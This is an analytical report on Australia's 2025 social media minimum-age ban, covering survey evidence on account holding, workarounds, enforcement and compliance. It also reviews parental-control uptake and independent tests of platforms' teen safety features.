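Australia's ban is broader than the American laws, which cover pornography sites. Since 10 December 2025, the main social media platforms have had to keep Australian children under 16 from holding accounts. As in the UK, the rule took effect everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare affected states with unaffected ones. Instead, they have questioned the same children before and after the ban, or compared teenagers on either side of the age limit. After three months, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account had fallen by about a fifth, but the share using the restricted platforms had fallen by only about 5%.

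### What the law requires

The law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The law exempts messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox.

Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The law doesn't require a particular method of age assurance, but the regulator told platforms before the start date that self-declaration alone would not be enough. The maximum fine for a company that fails to take reasonable steps was initially A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and a parent's consent doesn't exempt a child.

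The ban covers only accounts, so children can still legally watch videos or read posts without signing in, wherever a platform allows it. Even perfect compliance by platforms would not prevent this.

### Accounts fell further than use

The regulator's evaluation surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, each with a parent, in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform that they had used in the previous four weeks fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used any restricted platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.

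| Platform | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |

The share of children with a TikTok account fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the share using TikTok fell by only 1.2. Some children who lost their accounts presumably watched without one or used somebody else's. Snapchat was the only platform where use fell significantly, probably because it is built around messaging and offers little to someone who isn't signed in.

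The evaluation also followed the children who had accounts before the ban. The right-hand column is calculated from the published shares, which are rounded.

| Three months later | Share of all children | Share of earlier account holders |
|---|---|---|
| Still had an account | 37% | About 71% |
| Had no account but still used a restricted platform | 10% | About 19% |
| Had not used a restricted platform for four weeks | 3% | About 6% |
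| Unclear | About 2% | About 5% |

Only about 6% of the earlier account holders had stopped using the platforms altogether, and a few of them might have taken a break even without the ban. Since the ban began, 5% of all children had gained an account. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same share as before, and measures of sleep and wellbeing didn't change.

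These figures are counts of people, so they may not reflect a drop in the time children spend. The evaluation measured hours only in its second survey, when children reported an average of 2 hours 9 minutes on a school day.

The comparison has no control group, so it could overstate or understate the ban's effect. The children were about four months older in the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the ban may have reduced account ownership slightly more than the figures show. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place mostly during term, which could have changed children's habits even without a ban.

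News reports often give a much higher figure than 42.1% for children who kept their accounts. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), citing research that the government released in March, says that 7 in 10 underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the 7 in 10 counts only children who had accounts to begin with. Calculated that way, the later evaluation's figure is almost the same, at 71%.

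### Why children still had accounts

In the evaluation, the 357 children who still had accounts were asked how they had kept them. Children could give more than one reason, and those with several accounts could give different reasons for each.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
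| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and the platform restored the account | 2.5% |

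The most common reason is that the ban was not enforced. Between 12% and 39% of these children gave at least one of four deliberate workarounds as a reason (another method, a parent's help, a new account or a VPN), depending on how much the answers overlap. Where a check got a child's age wrong, the child may have done nothing to deceive it.

If a platform accepted a false listed age without checking further, that also counts as non-enforcement, because the regulator had told platforms not to rely on listed ages alone.

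Many of the false ages probably also predate the ban. Most platforms previously had a minimum age of 13, so a 10-year-old who wanted an account had to claim to be at least 13. Three years later, the account would list the 13-year-old as at least 16 and would pass a check of listed ages without the child lying again.

The 50.2% figure warrants some caution. Some of these children may have passed an age-inference check without noticing. It is also easier for a child to blame the platform than to admit to tricking it. The regulator also has an interest in the result because it is preparing a case against the platforms, although outside academics reviewed the evaluation.

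One parent quoted in the evaluation said their daughter's accounts had stayed open even though she had signed up with her real date of birth. Age-estimation error can't explain that case, because the platform already had her birth date.

### What a false age does to a child's protections

Platforms use the age on an account to decide which protections apply. Instagram, for example, makes teenagers' accounts private by default and limits who can message them. A child recorded as an adult does not get these settings and may see advertising and recommendations meant for adults.

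A 14-year-old whose account lists their age as 16 or 17 may still get most of a platform's teenage settings, but one listed as 18 gets none. The regulator's survey puts everyone listed as 16 or above in one group, so it doesn't show how many children have lost these protections.

The problem grows as the child gets older, because a false birth date stays on the account. A child who claimed to be 13 at age 10 is listed as an adult at 15. The ban has raised the age a new user must claim from 13 to 16, so a 12-year-old who signs up today as a 16-year-old will be listed as an adult at 14.

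A child whose account stays open under a true birth date can keep the teenage settings. The platform has failed to apply the law, but that child may be safer than one who evaded it by posing as an adult. Stronger enforcement could therefore make some children worse off if it mostly pushes them to claim a higher age.

The ban's effect on total harm depends on how many children stop using a platform and how many change their recorded age. In a hypothetical example, children spend 100 equally harmful hours on a platform before a ban. Afterwards, 10 of those hours stop, 60 continue as before and 30 continue on accounts that lost their teenage protections when the recorded age changed. The ban does more harm than good if those 30 hours become more than a third more harmful, because the added harm then exceeds the harm avoided in the 10 hours that stopped (30 × 1/3 = 10). The calculation excludes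 ages falsified before the ban, because the ban didn't cause them.

Children who watch without an account can't receive private messages on the platform, but the platform may not know that they are children.

### Other services and what parents know

Some activity may have moved to other services. In the eSafety Commissioner's evaluation, the share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. The regulator did not count either among the ten restricted platforms. The share using Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, as did the share using Kick, from 0.2% to 1.1%, but these increases aren't displacement in the usual sense because the ban covers both platforms.

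The largest change was in messaging, with the share of children using messaging services at least daily rising from 40.5% to 52.3%. Daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. The increase in messaging was significant only among girls, who hadn't started using social media less often, so they seem to have added messaging to their existing social media use. Boys reported using social media less often.

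The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. The other changes could be partly seasonal, and children's tastes in apps also shift from year to year. Even so, private messaging with friends is arguably one of the less worrying ways for children to spend the time.

Parents became less aware of their children's social media use. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase was significant only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

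Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed the ban had ended it. Parents may also have been unusually attentive just before the ban, when it was constantly in the news. Whatever the reason, parents who don't know their child is on a platform are less likely to notice when something goes wrong there.

### Teenagers just under and just over 16

A study in the medical journal *BMJ* tried to isolate the effect of the ban from everything else that changed at the time. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and questioned 408 of them again about three months after it began. (This is a different Barnes from the co-author of the 2016 work on internet blocking.)

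Their main method, regression discontinuity, uses the age limit as a natural experiment. Someone aged 15 years and 11 months is much like someone aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the ban covers only the younger one. Social media use normally changes gradually with age, so if the ban works, a graph of use against age should jump at 16. The researchers fitted one line to the data for teenagers below the limit and another to the data for those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at exactly 16.

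They found no clear gap in the share using social media every day. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That range includes nearly every possible result, from the ban greatly reducing daily use to greatly increasing it.

The interval is wide because few participants were close to 16. The analysis of daily use compared 49 adolescents below the age limit with 38 above it. Barnes and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, and they describe the study as underpowered. It would almost certainly have missed a smaller but still worthwhile effect, such as the ban persuading one in ten teenagers to give up daily use.

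The method has other problems here. At 16, Australians in most states reach the age of consent, can get a learner's driving licence and may leave or change school, all of which could affect social media use. Some participants who were just over 16 at the second survey were 15 when the ban began, so they may have lost accounts and only recently been able to return. They may also have friends who are still under 16, and if the ban made the platforms less attractive to the whole group, comparing its members with each other would hide some of the ban's effect.

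Simple before-and-after figures from the same study hint at a modest effect. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The difference between these changes suggests that the ban lowered daily use by 18 percentage points. Participants' answers to a separate question about the restricted platforms suggest a reduction of only 8 points, with daily use of at least one of them falling from 77% to 65% in the younger group and from 89% to 85% in the older one.

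Each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 13 points, by a rough calculation. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Before the ban, 80% of the older group said they used social media every day, yet 89% said they used a restricted platform every day. Perhaps some didn't think of YouTube as social media.

The study supports the regulator's explanation of how children stayed on the platforms. Of the 14- and 15-year-old users, 68% had used their own account, 19% a fake account, 9% someone else's account and 2% a VPN or similar tool. Using someone else's account was more common among 12- and 13-year-olds, at 29%. About a third of the under-16s still using restricted platforms had not faced an age check, and the others most often reported being asked their age.

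### How many gave up the platforms

In *Why Bans Fail*, the first version of a working paper, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) estimated how many teenagers had stopped using the restricted platforms. In March and early April 2026 they surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, 45% of whom were young enough for the ban to apply.

Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds. The researchers assumed that the younger group would have matched the older one if there had been no ban:

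adherence = 1 − 63.8/87.1 ≈ 27%.

That assumption probably overstates adherence, because use also rises with age among those over the limit. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as 16-year-olds (81%) without the ban, estimated adherence falls to 21%. If the baseline is instead American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used one of the platforms, the estimate is higher, at 35%.

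The researchers also checked whether teenagers were hiding their use. They used a randomised-response question, in which chance partly determines each answer, so no answer reveals what the person did. The result was almost the same, 64.5%.

"Adherence" here is a stricter standard than the law. A 15-year-old who watches YouTube without signing in counts as a user of a restricted platform, even though the law allows signed-out viewing.

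The revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) puts the first adherence figure at about 25% and reports that adherence had fallen to about 5% two months later, around six months after the ban began. If that is right, most of the initial effect had disappeared by then.

The size of the fall is uncertain, because another survey suggests that adherence was already low in March. In the *BMJ* study, 89% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the previous week, compared with 96% of those aged 16 and over. The same formula gives an adherence of only about 7%. The first Bursztyn survey may have missed some use, since it found lower rates even among teenagers old enough to have accounts. Adherence may therefore have started below 25% and closer to 5%. Either way, very few teenagers in this age group seem to have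 been avoiding the platforms by the middle of 2026.

### The tipping-point argument

Bursztyn and Sunstein write in *There Is a Better Way* that a teenager who quits social media on her own is often the only one missing from the group chat where her friends make plans. This is an argument for a ban, because a law could in principle get everyone to leave at once. It also explains why a ban that many teenagers evade might fail, since those who left have a reason to return if most of their friends stay.

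Bursztyn and colleagues asked 328 Australians aged 13 to 18 what share of their peers would have to comply with the ban before they would comply themselves. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the average answer was 68%, but they believed about 30% of their peers were complying.

A hypothetical group of 100 teenagers illustrates the argument. Fifteen would stay off the platforms whatever anyone else did. Another 25 would stay off if half the group did, 30 if three-quarters did, and the remaining 30 only if everyone else did. The average threshold is 65%, close to the survey's figure.

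If a ban gets 27 people in a group of 100 to leave the platforms, only 15 are content to stay away with so few others gone, and the other 12 return. If it gets 67 to leave, which is more than the average threshold for staying away, only 40 are content with that number, so the other 27 return. Fewer than half the group is then off the platforms, so another 25 return, and compliance ends at 15 again.

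A given level of compliance can last only if at least that many people are willing to comply when compliance is at that level, so the average threshold is not a tipping point. In the answers that Bursztyn and colleagues collected, too few people were willing at almost every level, and the only stable point was about 15% compliance. Taken literally, this means that even if a ban got two-thirds of teenagers off the platforms, compliance would then fall unless enforcement kept them off or their preferences changed.

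Answers to a more direct question also match the 15% closely. Among teenagers who were complying, 42% said they would stop if only a third of their peers complied. If 42% of the original 27% stopped, about 16% would still comply.

Popularity may also make leaving harder. In the survey, 44% of respondents thought that teenagers who complied were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5% thought they were more popular. Among respondents who thought more of their close friends were still on the platforms, 81% had used one in the past week, compared with 37% of the others. But friends tend to have similar tastes, so this doesn't show that they influenced one another.

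There is good reason to doubt the thresholds. Teenagers who were already complying said they needed 60% of their peers to do the same, but believed only 45% were. Many of them were evidently complying even though their stated threshold hadn't been met. People may be poor at predicting what they would do in a situation they haven't faced.

The regulator's evaluation also found a larger change in social norms than the argument implies. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. These children were younger on average, and news coverage could have changed their perceptions. Still, if younger children now feel less pressure to join, their thresholds may be lower when they reach 14.

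The later fall to about 5% is in the direction the theory predicts, but it could also have happened because teenagers learned easier workarounds or realised that the platforms weren't checking. Two of the researchers, Bursztyn and Duckworth, have a commercial interest in alternatives to a ban. Both own shares in NOMO Technologies, which makes digital wellness tools. Bursztyn runs the company and Duckworth advises it.

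### Did the platforms fail, or did the design?

The regulator blames the platforms, arguing that the ban can't have its intended effects until they find and remove underage accounts, and that they hadn't done so by April 2026. The evidence for this is strong. Half of the children who still had accounts said no platform had asked them to verify their age, and 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds in the first Bursztyn survey hadn't had an account removed.

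On the other reading, better enforcement would achieve little because the ban's design leaves children too many ways back onto the platforms. They face no penalty, can open new accounts and can legally watch without an account. In the Bursztyn survey, 75% of 14- and 15-year-olds said getting round the restrictions was easy or very easy. The regulator found that about three in four children who lost all their accounts still used a restricted platform.

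Children had little reason to try a VPN while their ordinary accounts still worked, so the low rates of VPN use might rise if platforms began to check properly. The surveys also differ on how common VPNs were. In the regulator's survey, 7.4% of remaining account holders mentioned one, compared with 30% in the Bursztyn survey, which covered workarounds that teenagers had seen as well as those they had used.

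About 35% of children who previously had accounts told the regulator that a platform had shut down at least one of their accounts because of the law, but only about 25% had no account three months later. Some of those who lost an account, perhaps more than a quarter, therefore still had one. They either had an account on another platform, which points to patchy enforcement, or had opened a new one on the same platform, which points to circumvention.

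Children seem to have kept their accounts in the first few months mainly because the ban was not enforced. Better checks would probably reduce account holding much further, especially among younger children. Whether they would reduce use by a similar amount is much less clear, because signed-out viewing is legal and the evidence so far is that most children who lose their accounts turn to it. An account ban seems likely to restrict posting and messaging more than watching.

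Bursztyn and colleagues suggest basing the ban on school year, which would address peer pressure directly. School classes mix children on either side of 16, and the 15-year-olds they surveyed estimated that nearly four in ten of their classmates were already old enough to have accounts. A ban based on school year would put everyone in a class under the same rule, but platforms would then have to find out a child's school year as well as their age.

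### Enforcement since March 2026

The regulator announced in March 2026 that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that the government said in June that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts held by under-16s, but that many children were still using social media. The 5 million figure doesn't measure how many children left the platforms, because one child can have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

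The government responded with a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from the platforms and the outside companies that check ages for them. This evidence could include board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reported that a Senate committee backed the bill in August.

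By October the regulator had the new powers. *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five platforms and that the regulator was using the powers to prepare its case. The article gave the maximum fine as A$109.2 million. The law sets fines in penalty units, so the increase from A$99 million probably reflects a rise in the value of a unit.

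Access to internal records could help settle the argument about the platforms. Surveys can show that a child was never asked for proof of age, but only the company knows whether it had already worked out that the child was under 16.

On 3 and 4 November, Australia's High Court heard challenges to the law by Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, which argue that the ban restricts political communication. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government defended it as a "modest" measure to reduce harm (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by the end of November, and the regulator does not appear to have filed its case against the platforms.

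## Parental controls on platforms: uptake and results

Parental controls on social media leave parents to decide whether a child under 16 may have an account, which Australia's ban does not. But most of these controls are opt-in, and few parents switch them on. Published uptake is below 10% on each of Instagram, Snapchat and Discord, so most teenagers on those services had no parental control to get round.

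### How a linked account works

Meta's supervision feature on Instagram links a parent's account to a teenager's once the teenager accepts the parent's invitation. The parent can then set a daily time limit, block the app at certain hours and see whom the teenager has messaged in the past seven days. Since May 2026, a single invitation has also covered Facebook, Messenger and Meta Horizon, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026).

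Meta also alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Parents learn that their teenager has reported a post only if the teenager chooses to share that.

Supervision also determines who can loosen Instagram's default settings. Users listed as 13 to 17 automatically get a Teen Account, which starts with a stricter content filter. A teenager who wants a looser filter needs permission from a parent who has supervision switched on. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can make their accounts public on their own unless a parent supervises them, according to All About Cookies' *How To Set Up Instagram Parental Controls (2026 Guide for Parents)*.

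Phones have a similar arrangement. With Apple's Family Sharing or Google's Family Link, a parent adds the child's account to a family group and can then limit screen time or approve new apps.

| Stage | What the control depends on | How a teenager can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | The age listed on the account | Claim to be an adult |
| Invitation | The teenager accepting it | Decline or ignore it |
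| Everyday use | The teenager staying on the linked account or device | Use a second account, another app or someone else's device |
| Ending the link | The teenager's continued consent | Withdraw from supervision |

When Meta introduced supervision in 2022, either side could end it and the other received a notice.

Of the ways teenagers can get around parental controls, a second account is probably the easiest to hide. In tests for *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the American children's charity Fairplay and several partners, the supervising parent got no sign that the teenager had another account on the same phone.

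### How many families use the tools

At the end of 2022, when Instagram's supervision feature was only nine months old, fewer than 10% of teenagers on the platform had it switched on, according to unnamed insiders in a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quoted. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* adds that child-safety experts inside Meta had long warned against relying on such features because so few people used them.

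Fewer than 1% of parents were using Snapchat's and Discord's monitoring tools, according to NBC News' *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. The companies gave the figures in writing to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2024, two months after a hearing on child safety.

Uptake on Instagram has grown since then. In May 2026 Meta said the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number or the share. A rise from 2% to just over 4% would fit that claim, as would a rise from 10% to over 20%.

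Some of that growth may come from teenagers who want fewer restrictions. A parent has to switch on supervision before loosening the content filter, so a 15-year-old who finds the default too strict has a reason to ask for supervision. A rise in supervised accounts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more accounts are restricted.

According to Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, YouTube said in June 2026 that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts felt more confident about their child's safety, and TikTok promoted its Family Pairing tool. Neither statement gave the share of families using the tools.

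Parents report higher rates in surveys. In the 2023 American Family Survey, 36% of parents who worried about their children's time online said they restricted it, as Church News (2023) reported. Among parents worried about inappropriate content, 28% said they restricted it, and among those worried about predators, 26% said they restricted contact.

A survey of parents of 9- to 16-year-olds found that 11% in Lithuania used parental controls, compared with 24% in Germany and about a third in Norway, Poland and Spain (cited in Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023, *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*).

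| Control | Date | Share using it | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram supervision | End of 2022 | Under 10% | Teenagers on Instagram |
| Snapchat and Discord tools | March 2024 | Under 1% | Parents |
| Any restriction on time | 2023 | 36% | American parents worried about time online |
| Any restriction on content | 2023 | 28% | American parents worried about content |
| Any parental control tool | Published 2020 | 11% to about a third | Parents in five European countries |

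The survey figures and the company figures can both be right. A parent who bans phones after nine o'clock restricts time online without software, and a parent who sets a limit on the phone itself may see no need for Snapchat's tool. The surveys also include parents of younger children, who are more likely to use controls. Company records are the better measure of a particular tool's uptake, but they don't show how many children have no restrictions at all.

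Device controls seem to become less common just as children start using social media. Content filters on American children's devices are most common at age 4 and decline steadily after that, according to an Institute for Family Studies report summarised in BrightCanary's *Instagram Instants, Age Verification Doesn't Work, and More 3-Year-Olds Have iPads*. By age 17 the most common parental control is location tracking, which shows parents where a teenager is but doesn't limit what the teenager does online.

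### Why uptake is low

Many parents don't know that parental controls exist. In a poll by Ipsos (2023), 70% of parents whose children used social media knew about the controls on video streaming services, but only 43% knew about those on apps for sharing videos and images.

The work of setting up controls is another obstacle. *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a report by Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, counted 747 safety tools on eight popular services, up from 121 in 2023. The total includes tools for users themselves as well as for parents, and the users' tools account for most of the growth. Parent Zone also now counts each option in a bundle separately, so the real increase is smaller than sixfold.

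Parental controls have become quicker to set up. Parent Zone's researcher took three and a half hours to find and activate all the tools, compared with seven hours in 2023. That time excludes the wait for approval on X, which requires a parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate and says approval can take up to 60 days.

In Parent Zone's survey of 50 parents, 68% said that most or all of the time they could find the controls they needed. The sample is small, and parents could judge only the tools they already knew about. Several parents said they had set restrictions but their children still saw unsuitable material.

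Better instructions may not be enough. In the Chilean trial described earlier, only about 15% of parents accepted direct help installing controls that were free and already built into their child's laptop.

### Settings that are on from the start

Default-on settings avoid the uptake problem. When Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, it said it would move all teenagers into them automatically. Besides the privacy and messaging limits described earlier, the accounts mute notifications overnight and remind users to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day.

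These settings don't apply to teenagers whose accounts list an adult age. In 2025, Meta began using AI in the United States to look for such accounts and move them into the teenage settings, but Fairplay's description of that effort doesn't include how many it finds.

Default settings also tend to be easier to dismiss. Users can "snooze" the daily reminders on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, but Meta and YouTube told CNN that users can't dismiss a time limit set by a parent. According to Maheshwari in *TikTok Claims It’s Limiting Teen Screen Time. Teens Say It Isn’t*, TikTok's 60-minute limit for under-18s is on by default, but a passcode overrides it, and the hope is that it will work as a "speed bump".

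A weak default can reduce use more than a strong opt-in tool. Suppose a default reminder covers 80% of teenagers' time on a service and cuts that time by 5%, while an opt-in parental limit covers 10% and cuts it by 30%. The reminder reduces total use by 4% and the parental limit by 3%. These numbers are invented, and no platform has published the real ones.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have been moving towards child-safety tools that users or parents must operate. Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation compared the four companies' child-safety changes. Default protections were the most common type of change between 2017 and 2024, but tools such as parental controls were the most common between 2024 and 2026, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). The researchers found little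 independently audited evidence of how many people use these tools or how well they work.

### What 40 studies found

Stoilova and her co-authors carried out the most thorough review of parental controls. They searched five databases for studies published from 2010 to March 2021, found 1,656 articles and selected 40 studies that met their standards. Thirty of these reported some effect on children or families. The table counts a study more than once if it found several kinds of result.

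| Result | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 17 | Less exposure to sexual content, less cyberbullying |
| No change | 12 | No reduction in risk, or no loss of online opportunities |
| Limiting | 6 | Less socialising online, less privacy |
| Adverse | 8 | Family conflict, loss of trust |

Counting the results overstates how clearly the 17 beneficial ones outweigh the others. The effects were generally small, and 20 of the 30 studies were surveys, which have the same weakness as the comparisons of homes with and without web filters. Boys at one Australian school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school also taught media literacy and toughened its discipline.

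Some of the 12 findings of "no change" favor the tools, because they show that controls did not restrict useful activities. Others show no protective effect. In an American study of girls with a history of maltreatment, parents' broader involvement was associated with less exposure to sexual content, but control software alone was not.

Most of the adverse results come from interviews and app reviews. One exception is a Latvian study that followed children for a year and found that those whose parents used controls were more likely to develop compulsive internet use. The researchers blamed overly strict parenting, but as with home filters, some parents may have installed controls in response to early signs of a problem.

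Stoilova and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support parental controls as a stand-alone measure, though parents valued them as part of a broader approach. That seems right, but the review contains little evidence on linking parents' and teenagers' social media accounts. Its search ended a year before Instagram introduced supervision, so the studies mostly concern filters, monitoring apps and device settings. No later trial seems to have randomly assigned families to link their accounts.

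### Meta's own study

The closest thing to direct evidence is a finding from Project MYST, research that Meta conducted with the University of Chicago, that parental supervision had little effect on how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. A lawyer cited the finding at a jury trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, on behalf of a young woman who said social media had harmed her mental health.

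MYST surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*. Parental supervision had no significant link to teenagers' social media use in either group's answers. The research also found that teenagers who had been through stressful events were less able to regulate their use, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026).

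MYST is stronger evidence against a large benefit of supervision than against a small one. Here too, some parents may have stepped in because a teenager was already struggling. The survey's measure of supervision may also reflect household rules more than Instagram's tool, which few families used. The finding is about control over use, so it doesn't show whether supervision reduces contact with strangers or exposure to harmful posts.

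The finding is somewhat more credible because it went against the interest of Meta, which promotes parental controls as a remedy for the problem it was studying. But the public learned of it through one side in a trial, and news reports give few details of the questions. Duffy reported that Meta and YouTube were found liable this year for intentionally addicting and harming young people.

### Testing Instagram's safety features

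Surveys can't show whether a feature works when someone uses it. Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower and former Facebook safety executive, tested Instagram's features in March 2025. He repeated the tests that June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay's report is based mainly on their results.

Meta's website listed 53 safety features for teenagers. The researchers tested 47, leaving out four that weren't mainly about safety and two that would have required them to upload harmful material. They set up accounts for a teenager trying to get round restrictions, a supervising parent, and adults or teenagers trying to contact the child. They ran the tests on new accounts and again two weeks later.

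A feature got a red rating if Meta had removed it, or if a user could get past it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. It got yellow if it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default, and green if it worked fully.

| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
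| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Nine of the 30 features rated red never appeared during testing and seemed to have been discontinued, so they were not being enforced. Nearly all the others failed because they were easy to evade.

Parental supervision had mixed results. Requiring a parent to approve changes to a teenager's settings worked as described. But the parent's view of the teenager's interests showed only topics the teenager had picked from a list. Nothing in the parent's view showed that the test accounts were receiving recommendations for sexual, violent and self-harm material.

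That gap could make a parent less watchful than having no tool. In May 2026 Meta extended the view to all the topics in its customisation feature, and it plans to notify some parents when a teenager adds a new one. But Meta doesn't allow topics that break its rules, so the list seems unlikely to warn a parent about harmful posts that the content filter has missed.

Fairplay's headline figure, that 64% of the features were red, isn't the share of current protections that fail. It is based on Meta's list of announcements going back to 2010, some of them about the same feature. The researchers also seem to have applied their scale loosely. By their written criteria, only features that are on by default could be green, yet users have to switch on most of the features the researchers describe as working.

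The tests show how easily a teenager can get past a feature, but not how many teenagers do. Fairplay and its partners also campaign for new online safety laws, but the university researchers took no part in the recommendations on legislation. Meta accused the report of misrepresentation, according to The Independent.

### The follow-up on four platforms

The university researchers widened their tests in 2026 to 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A feature passed if it worked as advertised and a young user could realistically find it. Only 35 passed. The failure rate was 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok.

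Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 features failed. Nine never appeared, eight worked but were too hard to find, and 34 didn't work or were trivial to get round. Twelve of those 34 were also hard to find. Only a third of the tools meant to curb compulsive use passed.

The companies disputed many of the results. Meta said that one prompt, which asks users to reconsider a hurtful comment, isn't meant to appear when the two people follow each other. It also said that some warnings may not have appeared because the test accounts never encountered the material that triggers them. Both explanations are plausible, and a few of the "missing" features may work in other conditions.

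Snapchat objected that many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass its protections, which most users wouldn't make. This is a fair objection to a test of ordinary use, but some teenagers do want to get past these features, and deliberate attempts are the right way to test whether the features stop them.

Meta also said that teenagers in Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. If so, the defaults could be helping even though testers can get around them, since most teenagers may never try to. The statement quoted by Duffy included no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement is.

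The 2026 audit did not cover parental controls, so it does not show whether supervision has improved. It does support the case for safe defaults. Laura Edelson, who led the research, said that making the safest experience the default "works very well". Instagram, for example, makes new teenage accounts private by default.

### Trust between parent and child

Parental controls can also damage the relationship between parent and child, which they depend on. *Protection or Punishment?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) examined 58 popular Android parental control apps and analysed 3,264 reviews by parents and children. The apps differed in how finely parents could adjust them, how much they showed the child of what the app was doing, and whether they encouraged parents and children to talk.

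Wang and colleagues recommend matching restrictions to a child's age and skills, easing them as the child learns to handle risks, and having parents and children talk to reach agreements. The reviews show what children object to, but they can't show how common those objections are, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews.

Wang and colleagues also cite a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers in which more parental control was associated with more online risk. Again, parents may have increased control in response to the risk rather than caused it. Parent Zone cites a finding that about a third of British parents say limiting their child's time online leads to conflict, but some conflict is likely when a limit has any effect.

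Secret monitoring may be the more avoidable problem. A teenager who discovers it has a reason to open a second account and to keep quiet when something goes wrong. Instagram's supervision has an advantage over covert software because the teenager has to accept an invitation. But teenagers can also refuse it, including those whose parents are most worried.

### Where the tools have the best case

Parental controls make most sense for younger children, who depend on their parents for devices and have less practice at getting round restrictions. TikTok's version for under-13s, which passed the 2026 audit, goes further by removing search and messaging. A child who gives an age under 13 when signing up can't simply try again with a higher age on the same device.

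There is also a reasonable case for using filters against accidental exposure, where the child isn't trying to get around them. But the filters have to work, and all eight of Instagram's sensitive-content features failed the 2025 tests.

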